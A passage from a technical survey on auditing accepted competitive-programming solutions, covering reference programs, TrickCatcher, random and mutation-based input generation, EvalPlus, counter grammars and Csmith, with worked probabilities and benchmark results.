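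It is sensible to compare the fast reference with brute force on every small input, or as many as time allows, before using it on large inputs. This exposes faulty logic in the reference, but it can miss errors that appear only at scale, such as integer overflow, where a number is too large or too small for its variable to store. A language model that classified the 589 AtCoder findings labeled 62 as overflow. The labels are rough, as a second model agreed with only 43% of a sample of them. Some overflows need only a few very large values, and a brute-force program in Python can catch those on short inputs because Python's integers don't overflow.

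Brute force doesn't protect against a misread problem statement, because a programmer who misunderstands the task will implement the wrong definition. A new program can repeat the candidate's mistake even if its author has never seen the candidate. To recheck all 589 findings, Xie and colleagues had a new solver written for each problem. For wrong outputs, the model that did the rechecking had access to neither the submissions nor the expected outputs. On abc145_e, the new solver was based on the same misreading of the statement as the wrong submissions, so its outputs matched theirs. Brute-force checks by two different routes showed that the solver was wrong.

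The auditor can also work out the answer to a small counterexample by hand from the problem statement, which takes less than a minute for N = 3 above.

### Formally verified references

A formally verified program comes with a computer-checked proof that it meets a specification. The proof covers every valid input, including ones far too large for brute force.

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) produced such programs for 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. They wrote the programs in Rust and checked the proofs with the tool Verus. Besides preconditions, each specification has *postconditions*, the conditions a correct output must satisfy.

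The team wrote the first 91 by hand and used a coding agent for the rest. If the agent failed to verify a program within 20 minutes, an expert gave it guidance or finished the proof. If another 20 minutes weren't enough, the team dropped the problem. They also excluded problems that needed floating-point arithmetic or certain data structures, including priority queues, because Verus supports only part of Rust. At least two experts reviewed every problem they kept. The longest program has 334 lines, and the longest proof has 1,769.

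These limits rule out verification for many audits, because an auditor interested in a particular problem can't replace it with an easier one. Language models can't yet overcome these limits. GPT-5.5, the strongest model the team tested, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but completed the proof task for only 13.82%.

A proof also guarantees only what the specification states. The team tested the postconditions on valid inputs paired with deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 that were incomplete. One task asks for the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the value is absent. Its postcondition accepted [−9, −8], which can't be positions in any list. Until the team fixed the postcondition, the proof did not rule out such an output. The reference program may still have been correct, since every program in the set had also passed the online judge.

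### Auditing without a trusted reference

Sometimes the auditor has only the candidate, the problem statement and the existing tests. TrickCatcher is a method for this situation. Liu and colleagues first described it in 2024 under the name AID, after finding that only 6.3% of the failing tests were right when a language model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs directly. The 2025 version by Liu and colleagues works as follows:

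1. Give a language model the problem statement and the candidate, and ask it to repair any error it finds. Repeat this to get several variants.
2. Run the variants on the existing tests and discard any that fail.
3. Have the model write a generator, and use it to produce inputs.
4. Run the candidate and the remaining variants on each input. If every variant gives the same output as the candidate, discard the input.
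5. Otherwise, set aside the variants that agree with the candidate. Take the most common output among the rest as the expected output, and report the input as a failing test.

Step 5 ignores the majority because the variants start from the candidate's code and often inherit its error, so their agreement with the candidate is weak evidence that it is correct.

The haiku task shows how this helps. Suppose the candidate checks whether the sum equals 17, and the model returns the five programs from the first section's table as variants. Three pass the four existing tests: the correct program, a copy of the candidate, and the one that checks whether the sum is at most 17. On the input 5 4 8, the correct program prints NO and the other two print YES. A majority vote would choose YES and miss the error. TrickCatcher sets aside the two variants that agree with the candidate and correctly takes NO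 as the expected output.

The same rule causes false alarms. On the input 1 1 1, the candidate and two of the variants correctly print NO. The variant that checks for a sum of at most 17 prints YES, so TrickCatcher takes YES as the expected output. Of the 1,000 valid inputs, 500 have a sum below 17 and would trigger this false alarm, while 72 expose a real error. A single bad variant that passes the existing tests can therefore produce far more false alarms than real findings.

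In practice the results were much better. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 366 human-written and 151 model-written programs, all wrongly accepted. They compared it with Differential Prompting Plus, an adaptation of an earlier method in which a model writes programs from the statement alone and a majority vote decides the expected output. *Precision* is the share of reported failing tests that reveal a real error. *Recall* is the number of correct detections divided by correct detections plus misses. The table shows averages over repeated runs with ten variants written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

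| Wrong programs | TrickCatcher recall | TrickCatcher precision | Majority-vote recall | Majority-vote precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyBugs, 251 in C++ | 29.4% | 69.6% | 15.5% | 60.8% |
| TrickyBugs, 115 in Python | 29.1% | 77.8% | 23.2% | 70.3% |
| EvalPlus, 151 in Python | 37.1% | 83.1% | 22.3% | 90.4% |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring the majority, because the two methods also generate their programs and inputs differently. A separate experiment on the C++ programs kept the generation of variants and inputs the same and replaced only the majority vote with TrickCatcher's rule. Precision rose from 48% to 59% and recall from 16% to 22%.

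When the model wrote the variants from the problem statement alone, precision was 76% and recall was 26%. Using repaired versions of the candidate's code instead lowered precision to 70% and raised recall to 29%.

All the precision figures come from programs already known to be wrong. In a real audit most candidates are correct, and every alarm about a correct program is false. Liu and colleagues measured these false alarms separately on EvalPlus's correct solutions, with 100 inputs per program. TrickCatcher raised an average of 2.57 false alarms per program with two variants and 5.00 with ten, because each extra variant may produce a wrong output that differs from the candidate's.

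As the number of programs grew, majority voting's false alarms from wrong expected outputs fell from 14.01 to 1.67. Invalid inputs caused about 26 more false alarms per program, but a good validator would remove most of those. With ten variants and a validator, majority voting might therefore flag correct programs less often than TrickCatcher does.

As a rough calculation, suppose 44 of 1,000 candidates are wrong, about the minimum rate in the AtCoder audit, and each candidate is run on 100 inputs. At five false alarms per correct program, TrickCatcher would raise 4,780 false alarms. The wrong programs could produce at most 4,400 real ones, even if every input exposed an error. More than half of the alarms would be false, so TrickCatcher's expected outputs are best treated as tentative until checked by hand or by brute force.

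A variant can help find an error without being fully correct. Among the variants that gave the right output for at least one real error, 23.2% for TrickyBugs and 15.0% for EvalPlus were wrong on some other input.

Better models also help. On the EvalPlus programs with five variants, switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-V3 raised precision from 84.1% to 90.9% and recall from 36.0% to 44.3%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably write better variants. But those variants may still share mistakes, as the model-written programs did on the 15 disputed Codeforces inputs.

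## Random and mutated inputs

Once the auditor has a validator and a reference, they need test inputs. The simplest generator picks each value uniformly at random from the range in the problem statement. The auditor can also list every small input or make small changes to existing inputs. None of these methods requires looking at the candidate's code.

### How many random inputs it takes

Let p be the share of a generator's inputs on which the candidate fails. One random input misses the error with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

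P(at least one failure in n inputs) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the error with 95% probability, the auditor needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, this minimum is roughly 3/p.

On the haiku task, the sum-to-17 program fails on 72 of the 1,000 valid triples, so p is 7.2%. Forty random inputs find the error with probability 94.97%, and 41 are enough for 95%. (The shortcut 3/p gives 42.)

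| Share of inputs that expose the error | Inputs for 95% | Inputs for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 7.2% (haiku task) | 41 | 62 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

The value of p depends on the generator as much as on the candidate. The same error can be easy to hit with one generator and practically impossible with another.

### Choosing the size of the numbers

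Suppose the haiku task allowed phrase lengths up to a billion instead of 10. The wrong program would still fail only when the three numbers sum to 17 and aren't a permutation of (5, 5, 7). There would be 117 such triples, including ones with a number above 10, such as (1, 1, 15), among 10²⁷ valid inputs. Uniform sampling would need about 2.6 × 10²⁵ inputs for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take about 800 million years at a billion inputs per second.

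All 117 failing triples contain only small numbers, so a generator that draws from 1 to 10 needs only 41 inputs to find one, even though the problem statement allows much larger numbers.

The auditor doesn't know in advance which size will expose an error, so a sensible generator draws the size first and then the values:

```python
import random

def make_triple(seed):
    r = random.Random(seed)
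    limit = 10 ** r.randint(1, 9)
    return [r.randint(1, limit) for _ in range(3)]
```

One input in nine now has a limit of 10, which raises p to about 0.8%. The auditor needs 373 inputs for a 95% chance of exposing the bug. That is nine times as many as with the ideal limit, but running them still takes only seconds.

All three numbers share a limit in this version. If a separate limit were drawn for each, all three limits would be 10 only once in 729 inputs, and the auditor would need about 21,000 inputs. Separate limits are better at exposing errors that appear only when a huge value is next to a small one, so it makes sense to use both methods.

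Records from Codeforces also suggest that short inputs expose many errors. Contestants there can earn points by "hacking" a rival's program that has passed the first tests, which means submitting an input that breaks it. Hort and Moonen collected 393,382 successful hacks. The site had abbreviated the input in 104,765 of them because it was too long, and the other 73% were short enough to record in full. This may partly reflect what people can type during a contest, since time is limited and they lose points for a wrong attempt.

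Large inputs are still necessary. In Hort and Moonen's breakdown, more than a fifth of successful hacks made the program exceed its time limit, and causing a timeout often requires as many lines of input as the problem statement allows. Triggering integer overflow can also require large values. A generator should therefore produce many small inputs, some at the maximum, and some in between.

### Trying every small input

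If there are few enough small inputs, the auditor can run them all. Random draws repeat some inputs, so 1,000 draws from the 1,000 haiku inputs leave about 37% of them untried. If an error affects only one triple, the auditor needs 2,995 random draws for a 95% chance of finding it, while running all 1,000 inputs once is certain to find it.

The list doesn't have to cover every valid input to be useful. In the version of the haiku task with lengths up to a billion, 72 of the 1,000 triples with values up to 10 expose the error. On AtCoder's abc161_f, where N can reach 10¹², the wrong program from the previous section fails at N = 3, so an auditor who counts up from N = 2 finds the failure on the second run.

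Structured inputs become numerous much faster. There are 46,233 permutations of up to eight items. There are nⁿ⁻² trees on n numbered vertices, so an auditor can easily run all 18,249 trees with up to seven vertices, but there are already 100 million with exactly ten. (A tree can also appear in the input in many ways, since the edges may come in any order.)

Enumeration takes fewer runs when one input can hold several test cases. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reprints a Codeforces problem called Backspace. Given two strings s and t, a program must decide whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. One input may hold up to 100,000 pairs of strings, with up to 200,000 characters in total. The 126 strings of one to six letters that use only a and b form 15,876 ordered pairs, with 161,784 characters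 in total. These all fit in one valid input, so a single run of the candidate program tests every pair.

If the outputs differ on one pair, the auditor should run that pair alone. Sometimes the error disappears because it came from a variable that the program failed to clear after an earlier pair. The program is still wrong, but the counterexample must also include the earlier pair.

### Random tests on half a million accepted programs

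The largest test of plain random generation is *Who Judges the Judge*, the 2023 study of 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 AtCoder problems. A later paper by the same group, *TrickyBugs*, describes the procedure:

1. Take accepted submissions in C++, Java and Python from the CodeContests dataset, which had already removed duplicates. Most date from 2016 to 2021.
2. For each problem, write a generator by hand that samples every value uniformly from the range in the statement. Produce 100 inputs.
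3. Exclude problems that allow more than one correct output. This removed 48 problems and left 891.
4. Run every accepted program for a problem on the same inputs.
5. Take the most common output as correct, and mark every program that prints something else as wrong.

The study counted 3,440 errors in total. Its main result is that 43.4% of the problems had wrongly accepted programs. This percentage is probably based on the 891 problems that remained, because 387 out of 891 rounds to 43.4% and no whole number out of 939 does.

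The group later lowered its count to 3,043 wrong programs in 324 of the 891 problems (36.4%). The new count is the better one to cite because it leaves out some C++ programs that read variables before giving them a value. Such a program may print different outputs under different compiler settings, so it could fail on a researcher's machine and still work on AtCoder's.

To judge how reliable the votes in step 5 were, the group measured the share of programs that gave the most common output for each test. This share exceeded 95% for 89.7% of the dataset's C++ tests, 83.1% of its Java tests and 80.0% of its Python tests. They checked the remaining tests by hand.

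They also plotted how many wrong programs they had found after each additional input. The number of affected problems stopped rising after about 15 inputs, and the number of wrong programs after about 95. They concluded that 100 inputs were generally enough to reach the limit of their method.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a curve that levels off at 95 out of 100 inputs is flat for only the last five. By the detection formula, 100 inputs give a 95% chance of finding an error only if at least 3% of the generator's inputs expose it. If 0.1% do, the chance is less than 10%.

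Uniform sampling also leaves out most small cases. If the generator draws a list's length uniformly from 1 to 200,000, there is only a 0.5% chance that any of 100 inputs has ten items or fewer. Errors on very short lists would almost always go undetected, and running the same generator for longer would hardly help.

The study marked about 0.6% of accepted programs as wrong. The 2026 AtCoder audit, which used inputs from coding agents, confirmed that at least 4.4% were wrong. The two samples differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much better the agents' inputs were, but it is consistent with the suspicion that uniform sampling missed many wrong programs.

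Still, the result is impressive for such a simple method. The problems in the revised dataset had an average of 28.2 official tests, and 100 inputs from a short script exposed errors that all of those tests had missed.

### Changing inputs that already exist

Mutation makes a small random change to a valid input, called a seed, to produce a mutant. Mutants stay close to their seeds, which helps if the seeds are already close to inputs that cause a failure.

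The haiku suite, for example, has four inputs of three integers each, and each integer can go up or down by 1, so there are 24 possible changes. Two of them expose the sum-to-17 program by turning 5 6 7, which sums to 18, into 4 6 7 or 5 6 6. If the generator picks one of the 24 changes at random each time, 35 attempts give a 95% chance of exposing the program.

This number stays the same if the task allows lengths up to a billion, because whoever wrote the tests had already chosen values near the interesting ones. With only 1 1 1 and 10 10 10 as seeds, a mutant would need at least 13 such steps to reach a sum of 17.

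Li and colleagues used mutation to build the tests in CodeContests, the dataset on which they trained and evaluated AlphaCode, a code-writing system. They needed extra tests partly because Codeforces doesn't display test cases longer than about 400 characters in full. For each problem, they did the following:

1. Take an existing test input and change it at random. The possible changes were flipping bits in binary inputs, raising or lowering integers, and swapping or replacing characters in strings.
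2. Run 30 correct solutions on the mutant.
3. Keep the mutant if all 30 give the same output, and store that output as the expected one.
4. Stop after 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time.

Each problem used to evaluate AlphaCode had to have at least five hidden or generated tests, with at least two different expected outputs among them. Otherwise, a program that always prints NO could pass.

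Li and colleagues checked whether the tests had improved by manually examining one accepted solution to each of 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved. They did the same for APPS, an earlier dataset of programming problems, and for HumanEval. They called the share of these solutions that were wrong the false-positive rate.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
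|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests before the changes | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests after the changes | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The drop from 62% to 4% is far too large to be chance, but 4% of 50 is only two programs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The new tests and the removal of poorly tested problems both contributed, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't measure how many correct programs the new tests reject, and that number later turned out to be large.

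After the changes, 42% of the examined solutions were still correct but too slow (last column), probably because the visible seeds were short and the mutations didn't lengthen them. Mutations such as adding 1 to an integer or swapping two letters can't turn a list of five items into one of 200,000.

The agreement check in step 3 replaces both a validator and a reference, but it is a poor validator, which matters more in an audit than in a dataset. Wang and colleagues found that about a third of the generated tests were invalid, so 30 programs can evidently agree on the output for an input that breaks the rules.

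Like the stricter agreement rule in the previous section, the check discards any input that exposes an error in one of the accepted solutions it relies on. If wrong programs were spread evenly over the problems at the AtCoder audit's rate of 4.4%, about three-quarters of groups of 30 solutions would contain at least one. They aren't spread evenly, so the real share is probably lower.

### EvalPlus: seeds from a model, then mutation

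EvalPlus also used mutation to produce its extra tests for HumanEval. Liu and colleagues used a language model for the seeds because it could produce inputs with special structure, such as palindromes, but it was too slow and expensive to write all the tests. Their system handles each task as follows:

1. Show ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and ask for interesting new ones. Three different prompts give about 30 seeds in total.
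2. Discard any seed that violates the task's precondition, and put the rest in a pool.
3. Pick an input from the pool at random and mutate it according to its data type.
4. If the mutant meets the precondition, add it to the pool, so that later mutations can build on it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to generate 1,000 more inputs, with a budget of one hour.
6. Run the candidate and the reference on every input, and compare the outputs.

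The mutations in step 3 depend on the type of the value:

| Type | Possible mutations |
|---|---|
| Integer or decimal number | Add or subtract 1 |
| True/false value | Pick true or false at random |
| None (Python's empty value) | Leave it unchanged |
| String | Remove, repeat or mutate a piece of it |
| List | Remove or repeat an item, or insert or substitute a mutated item |
| Tuple or set | Treat it as a list, then convert it back |
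| Dictionary | Remove an entry, mutate its value, or add an entry with a mutated key and value |

EvalPlus applies its mutation rules recursively, so mutating a list of strings can change one letter in one string. It also collects fragments of earlier inputs and reuses them in new ones. This helps when two parts of an input have to match, because random changes rarely produce a match.

Liu and colleagues, for example, describe an error in a program that ChatGPT wrote to return the distinct elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. The program sorted the elements but then converted the result to a set, and Python sets don't preserve order. It returns the right order in the HumanEval tests that the paper shows, where the common elements are [], [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], but it fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

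The difference comes from how the standard Python interpreter stores sets. In a set of up to four small positive integers, each number's position depends on its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore stay in order, but 8 has remainder 0 and comes out before 1 and 6. Someone writing tests by hand would have no reason to think 8 was special.

Uniform random sampling would do badly here for a different reason. Two lists of five numbers drawn from 1 to a billion have about one chance in 40 million of sharing an element. Almost every test would therefore have an empty list as its correct output, and the program handles that case correctly.

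EvalPlus extended the HumanEval benchmark into HumanEval+, raising the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. Liu and colleagues ran programs from 26 language models on it. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% (145 of 164 tasks) to 76.2% (125 tasks), so the new tests rejected 20 programs that the old ones had accepted, nearly one in seven. A few may have failed only because they were slow, since EvalPlus stops a program that runs longer than four times the reference's time or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer.

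The ranking also changed. On the original tests, ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama both scored 73.2%, ahead of another open model, Phind-CodeLlama, at 71.3%. On the new tests, Phind-CodeLlama scored 67.1%, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%. The last two differ by only two tasks, so their order means little.

These scores are from 2023 and the models are all long out of date, but the finding about the tests still holds. A benchmark that researchers relied on to compare models had been accepting many wrong programs, and an hour of mutation per task was enough to expose them.

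### Broken structures and missed special cases

Mutation works well on HumanEval partly because its inputs are Python values. When EvalPlus removes an item from a list, the result is a shorter list. A contest input usually has the number of items before the items themselves, so removing an item without changing the count makes the input invalid.

Mutation makes trees invalid more often. The path with four vertices is written as n = 4 and the edges 1 2, 2 3 and 3 4. Adding or subtracting 1 at any one of these seven integers gives 14 mutants, of which only four are valid trees. Changing n leaves the wrong number of edges, and most changes to an edge either join a vertex to itself or refer to a vertex that doesn't exist. No mutant of a permutation is valid, because any change to one value creates a duplicate or goes out of range.

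A validator discards the broken mutants, so they don't cause correct programs to be flagged as wrong, but they waste time and can leave a problem with few tests. Li and colleagues couldn't reach 200 tests for 6.3% of their problems, which they attributed to complex input formats. Even EvalPlus, which mutates typed values, ended up with only 12 tests for one task.

Mutating the structure that an input represents, instead of its text, keeps every mutant valid. For example, a program can swap two entries of a permutation, or detach a leaf of a tree and attach it elsewhere, and then print the result in the required format. However, someone has to write these operations for each kind of structure.

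Random generation, by contrast, easily produces valid inputs but can miss extreme ones. For example, a generator can build a valid tree by attaching each new vertex to a randomly chosen earlier one, but with 200,000 vertices, such a tree is only about 30 levels deep. Python by default stops a program whose function calls nest more than about 1,000 deep, so a recursive Python candidate that doesn't raise this limit would handle these trees but crash on a long path. Generating more random trees of the same kind won't expose the error, so the generator has to build a long path deliberately.

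A random string of ten lowercase letters is a palindrome about once in 12 million draws, so a program that mishandles palindromes would pass nearly any random test. Restricting the alphabet to a and b raises the chance to one in 32, and this simple change works for many string problems.

Researchers now commonly combine random generators with generators that target difficult cases. Xie and colleagues used both kinds for *VeriContest* and produced an average of 246.4 tests per problem. Random generators take almost no effort to write, and they can find errors that nobody thought to look for, such as a set that puts 8 before 1.

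## Inputs generated from a grammar

A grammar describes a format as a set of rewriting rules, and a program can generate inputs by applying the rules at random. Two rules are enough for the haiku task:

```
INPUT  -> LENGTH LENGTH LENGTH
LENGTH -> 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10
```

Vertical bars separate alternatives. The generator starts with INPUT, replaces it with three LENGTH symbols, and replaces each of those with one of the ten numbers. Every result is valid because the rules can only produce three integers in range. For such a simple format, this is the same as drawing three random integers.

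In a context-free grammar like this one, a rule can replace its symbol wherever the symbol appears, regardless of what surrounds it. Such grammars are most useful for nested formats, such as arithmetic expressions:

```
EXPR -> number | ( EXPR + EXPR ) | ( EXPR * EXPR )
```

This grammar produces only valid expressions, which random characters rarely form. If the generator picks each of the three alternatives equally often, each EXPR turns into 4/3 new ones on average, and half of all derivations never end. (The probability q that a derivation ends satisfies q = 1/3 + 2q²/3, and the smaller solution is 1/2.) Practical generators therefore limit the depth or pick `number` more often.

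*Inputs from Hell* (2020) describes how to learn the probabilities of a grammar's rules from sample inputs. A generator can then produce inputs similar to the samples, or invert the probabilities to produce dissimilar ones. Inverting them looks more useful in an audit, because the candidate program has already passed the official tests and more inputs like those are less likely to expose an error.

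### Why an ordinary grammar can't count

Many contest inputs give a number n and then exactly n integers. A first attempt at a grammar might look like this:

```
INPUT -> n newline LIST
LIST  -> integer | LIST space integer
```

The grammar can generate the number 3 followed by three integers, but it can also generate 3 followed by only two integers, because the rules for LIST cannot refer to the value of n.

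No context-free grammar can ensure that n matches the length of the list if n is an ordinary decimal number without an upper limit. This follows from the pumping lemma, a standard theorem that any long enough text from a context-free grammar contains one or two pieces that can be repeated together any number of times without breaking the format. Suppose for simplicity that every integer in the list is 1. If the pieces lie only in the list, repeating them makes the list longer but leaves n the same. If they lie only in n, n grows but the list stays the same. If there is one piece in each, every repetition adds a fixed number of items to the list but makes n at least several times larger, so the two soon stop matching.

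Real problems limit n, so a context-free grammar could have a separate rule for each value. With n up to 200,000, it would need 200,000 rules.

### Adding a counter

*LogiCase* (Sung, Aditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced context-free grammars with counters. When the generator draws a value for n, it can attach that value to a symbol as a counter, and each use of the symbol's rule lowers the counter by one.

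Take an input that starts with the number of test cases, t. Each case has a line with n and a line with n integers. This is a simplified version of the paper's own example, in slightly different notation:

```
INPUT    -> t newline CASES(t)
CASES(i) -> CASES(i-1) newline CASE    if i > 1
CASES(1) -> CASE
CASE     -> n newline LIST(n)
LIST(i)  -> LIST(i-1) space a          if i > 1
LIST(1)  -> a
```

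A separate list of constraints gives the ranges of t, n and a. One derivation goes as follows, with a slash for each line break:

| Text so far | Step |
|---|---|
| INPUT | Start |
| 2 / CASES(2) | Draw t = 2 |
| 2 / CASES(1) / CASE | Lower the counter to 1 |
| 2 / CASE / CASE | Apply the rule for CASES(1) |
| 2 / 3 / LIST(3) / CASE | Draw n = 3 for the first case |
| 2 / 3 / LIST(2) a / CASE | Lower the counter to 2 |
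| 2 / 3 / LIST(1) a a / CASE | Lower the counter to 1 |
| 2 / 3 / a a a / CASE | Apply the rule for LIST(1) |
| 2 / 3 / 5 1 8 / CASE | Draw the three values |
| 2 / 3 / 5 1 8 / 1 / LIST(1) | Draw n = 1 for the second case |
| 2 / 3 / 5 1 8 / 1 / 4 | Apply the rule for LIST(1) and draw the value |

The size of the input depends on how the generator draws t and n. Sung and colleagues draw from the full range for long inputs. They shrink the width of the range to its logarithm for medium inputs, and to the logarithm of that logarithm for short ones. If n runs from 1 to 200,000 and the logarithms are natural, the upper limits for long, medium and short inputs are about 200,000, 13 and 3. They also try to include one input with every variable at its minimum.

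With hand-written grammars, ten inputs of mixed sizes per problem detected 83.4% of a set of wrong programs, compared with 78.2% for ten long inputs, 73.1% for ten medium ones, and 71.1% for ten short ones.

### Translating problem statements into grammars

Writing a grammar for every problem is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *From Natural Language Specifications to Program Input Parsers* (Lei, Long and colleagues, 2013) translated the input descriptions of 106 ICPC problems into tree structures, from which a tool could produce a grammar that includes sizes such as "N lines". The purpose was to write code that reads inputs, not generates them. The paper's statistical model reached an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 80.0%, against 66.7% for an earlier system.

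Sung and colleagues wrote grammars by hand for 1,500 problems from CodeContests. They used 1,200 of these to train CCFGT5, which consists of two fine-tuned copies of CodeT5, a small language model for code. One copy writes the rules and the other writes the constraints. For the evaluation, they kept 271 of the remaining 300 problems, leaving out six that had no wrong solutions to detect and 23 whose formats were too complex for their software.

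For each problem, up to ten programs labeled incorrect in CodeContests were run on ten generated inputs. The expected output for each input was the most common output of up to ten correct programs. If any input for a problem was invalid, the problem's detection score was zero.

| Source of the inputs | Problems with only valid inputs | Wrong programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written grammar | 100% | 83.4% |
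| Grammar from CCFGT5 | 81.2% | 67.7% |
| Grammar from ChatGPT | 77.9% | 65.3% |
| Inputs directly from ChatGPT | 79.0% | 63.5% |
| Grammar from Gemini | 44.7% | 39.7% |
| Inputs directly from Gemini | 61.3% | 44.2% |

Most of the differences in the last column come from the scoring rule. Dividing detection by validity gives about 83% for both the hand-written grammars and CCFGT5's, and 80% for ChatGPT's direct inputs, so the source of the inputs mattered much less once they were valid. Gemini did worse with grammars than without them, so a new notation helps only if the model can write it. The language models in this comparison are out of date, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with both approaches.

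Grammars helped more when the input format required counting. On the 159 problems that required no counting, the inputs ChatGPT wrote directly detected 74.4% of wrong programs, and those generated from CCFGT5's grammars detected 68.5%. On the 101 problems that needed one counted symbol, ChatGPT's inputs detected 47.6% and the grammar-generated inputs detected 65.3%.

Errors in a grammar are also easier to deal with than errors scattered among inputs. Of the inputs ChatGPT wrote directly, 91.4% were valid, but about a fifth of the problems had at least one invalid input. A grammar tends to be right or wrong as a whole, and a person can review six rules once instead of checking every input.

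An auditor should expect worse results than the experiment reported, for two reasons. The experiment counted an input as valid if the hand-written grammar could parse it, so the 100% in the first row was guaranteed. If a hand-written grammar omitted a condition in the problem statement, inputs that broke the condition would still count as valid. The experiment also used wrong programs that CodeContests had already labeled incorrect. An audit looks for wrong programs that passed the official tests, and their errors are probably harder to trigger.

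In one of the paper's failure cases, a Codeforces problem gives a number n with at most 10⁵ digits. CCFGT5 produced an English phrase instead of a formula, and the phrase limited n itself to 10⁵, not its number of digits. Sung and colleagues give the expected formula as n ≤ 10⁵, which has the same error. A generator that followed it would never produce a number with more than six digits, so it would miss any error that only longer numbers expose.

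In a follow-up, *SAGE* (2025), Aditi, Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-source language model to write these grammars, then trained it further by rewarding valid and general grammars. They report that it beat the previous best method by 15.92 percentage points in validity and 12.34 in detection. *Synthesizing Precise Protocol Specs from Natural Language for Effective Test Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to network protocols, but also uses an existing implementation to refine the formal description. That would be risky in an audit, because errors in the implementation could end up in the description of valid inputs.

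### Conditions on the whole input

Counters ensure the right number of items, but many problem statements also have conditions that involve all the items at once. For example, the numbers may all have to be different, the edges may have to form a connected graph, or the total of n over all test cases may have to stay below a limit.

The simplest remedy is to generate inputs from the grammar anyway and let a validator reject the bad ones. This works only while a reasonable share are valid. Suppose a problem asks for n different integers between 1 and 100, and the grammar draws each one independently. The probability that they are all different is

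(100/100) · (99/100) · (98/100) · … · ((101 − n)/100).

| n | Probability that all differ | Average attempts per valid input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.8% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 13.0% | 7.7 |
| 30 | 0.78% | 128 |
| 40 | 0.011% | 8,900 |
| 50 | 0.00003% | 3.3 million |

At n = 100, the input has to be a permutation, and the average number of attempts rises to about 10⁴². Shuffling the numbers from 1 to 100 and taking the first n gives a valid input every time.

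The same difficulty arises with trees. If a grammar produces n − 1 edges by drawing every endpoint at random, they form a tree with probability (n − 1)! · 2ⁿ⁻¹ / nⁿ, which is 18.75% for four vertices but only one in 1,644 for 20. Attaching each new vertex to an earlier one always produces a tree but favors shallow ones. Rejecting invalid inputs avoids this bias because the valid ones keep the relative probabilities that the grammar gave them.

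Limits on the total size of all test cases also require a different method. If a problem allows 10,000 test cases with a total n of at most 200,000, drawing each n from the full range would give a total of around a billion. The generator should choose the total first and divide it at random points. For example, dividing a total of 10 at 2 and 7 gives three cases of sizes 2, 5 and 3.

Libraries provide many of these constructions. *X-Coder* (2026) describes test generators that use CYaRon, a Python library with functions for graphs, trees, polygons and strings. Where no simple construction exists, a constraint solver may find an input. *Encoding and Reasoning about Arrays in Constraint Logic Programming with Sets* (2025) uses the solver {log} to produce tests for binary search. A formula describes the test case, such as a sorted array of length 5 and a value to look for, and the solver finds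 concrete numbers that satisfy it. This method suits short, intricate inputs better than lists of 200,000 items.

It is also possible to prove in advance that a generator's inputs will never need to be rejected. For *VeriContest*, Xie and colleagues had a language model write each generator with a condition on its output that implies the target program's precondition. They then used Verus to check that the output always meets that condition. The guarantee holds only if the precondition matches the problem statement.

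### Csmith and undefined behavior

The same difficulty arose on a larger scale in compiler testing. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which generates random C programs from a grammar for a large part of the language. But a program can follow C's grammar and still have undefined behavior, meaning the C standard doesn't restrict what happens when it runs.

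Two correct C compilers can give different results for `x + 1 > x` when x is a signed integer with the largest value its type can hold. The addition overflows, which is undefined in C. One compiler may replace the whole expression with 1, which is its value whenever the addition doesn't overflow. Another may let the addition wrap around to a negative number and give 0.

Csmith avoids generating tests that break the C standard, which McKeeman's earlier system generated and then discarded. While it builds a program, Csmith tracks where each pointer may point and rejects any step that would make the program unsafe. It also replaces ordinary arithmetic with small functions that check for overflow first. Each generated program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. If the checksum differs between two compilers, at least one of them is wrong.

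Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. These reports would have been much less convincing if the test programs had contained undefined behavior, because compiler developers could have dismissed them, just as a contestant can dismiss an invalid input.

### Many different inputs, few disagreements

A generator may produce many varied tests and still find few differences. In *DIFFSPEC*, Rao, Ramananandro and colleagues (2024) tested three implementations of eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel. Their baseline fuzzer, which picked valid instruction codes at random and filled in random arguments, produced 200,000 tests in about 12 hours. Only four made the implementations behave differently.

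DiffSpec, their own method, found 1,901 such tests in the same time. It gives a language model each instruction's written specification, categories of past bugs, and differences between the implementations' source code. One of its tests has two instructions, which load a value from memory containing zeros and exit. Two implementations returned 0, but Linux returned a different value because it was leaking kernel memory.

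The fuzzer's programs were orders of magnitude more varied than DiffSpec's. All of them were valid by the paper's measure, compared with 69.4% of DiffSpec's, but that measure counts programs as valid even when every implementation refuses to run them. The fuzzer probably did poorly because random instructions rarely form a meaningful program, so all three implementations rejected most of its programs in the same way.

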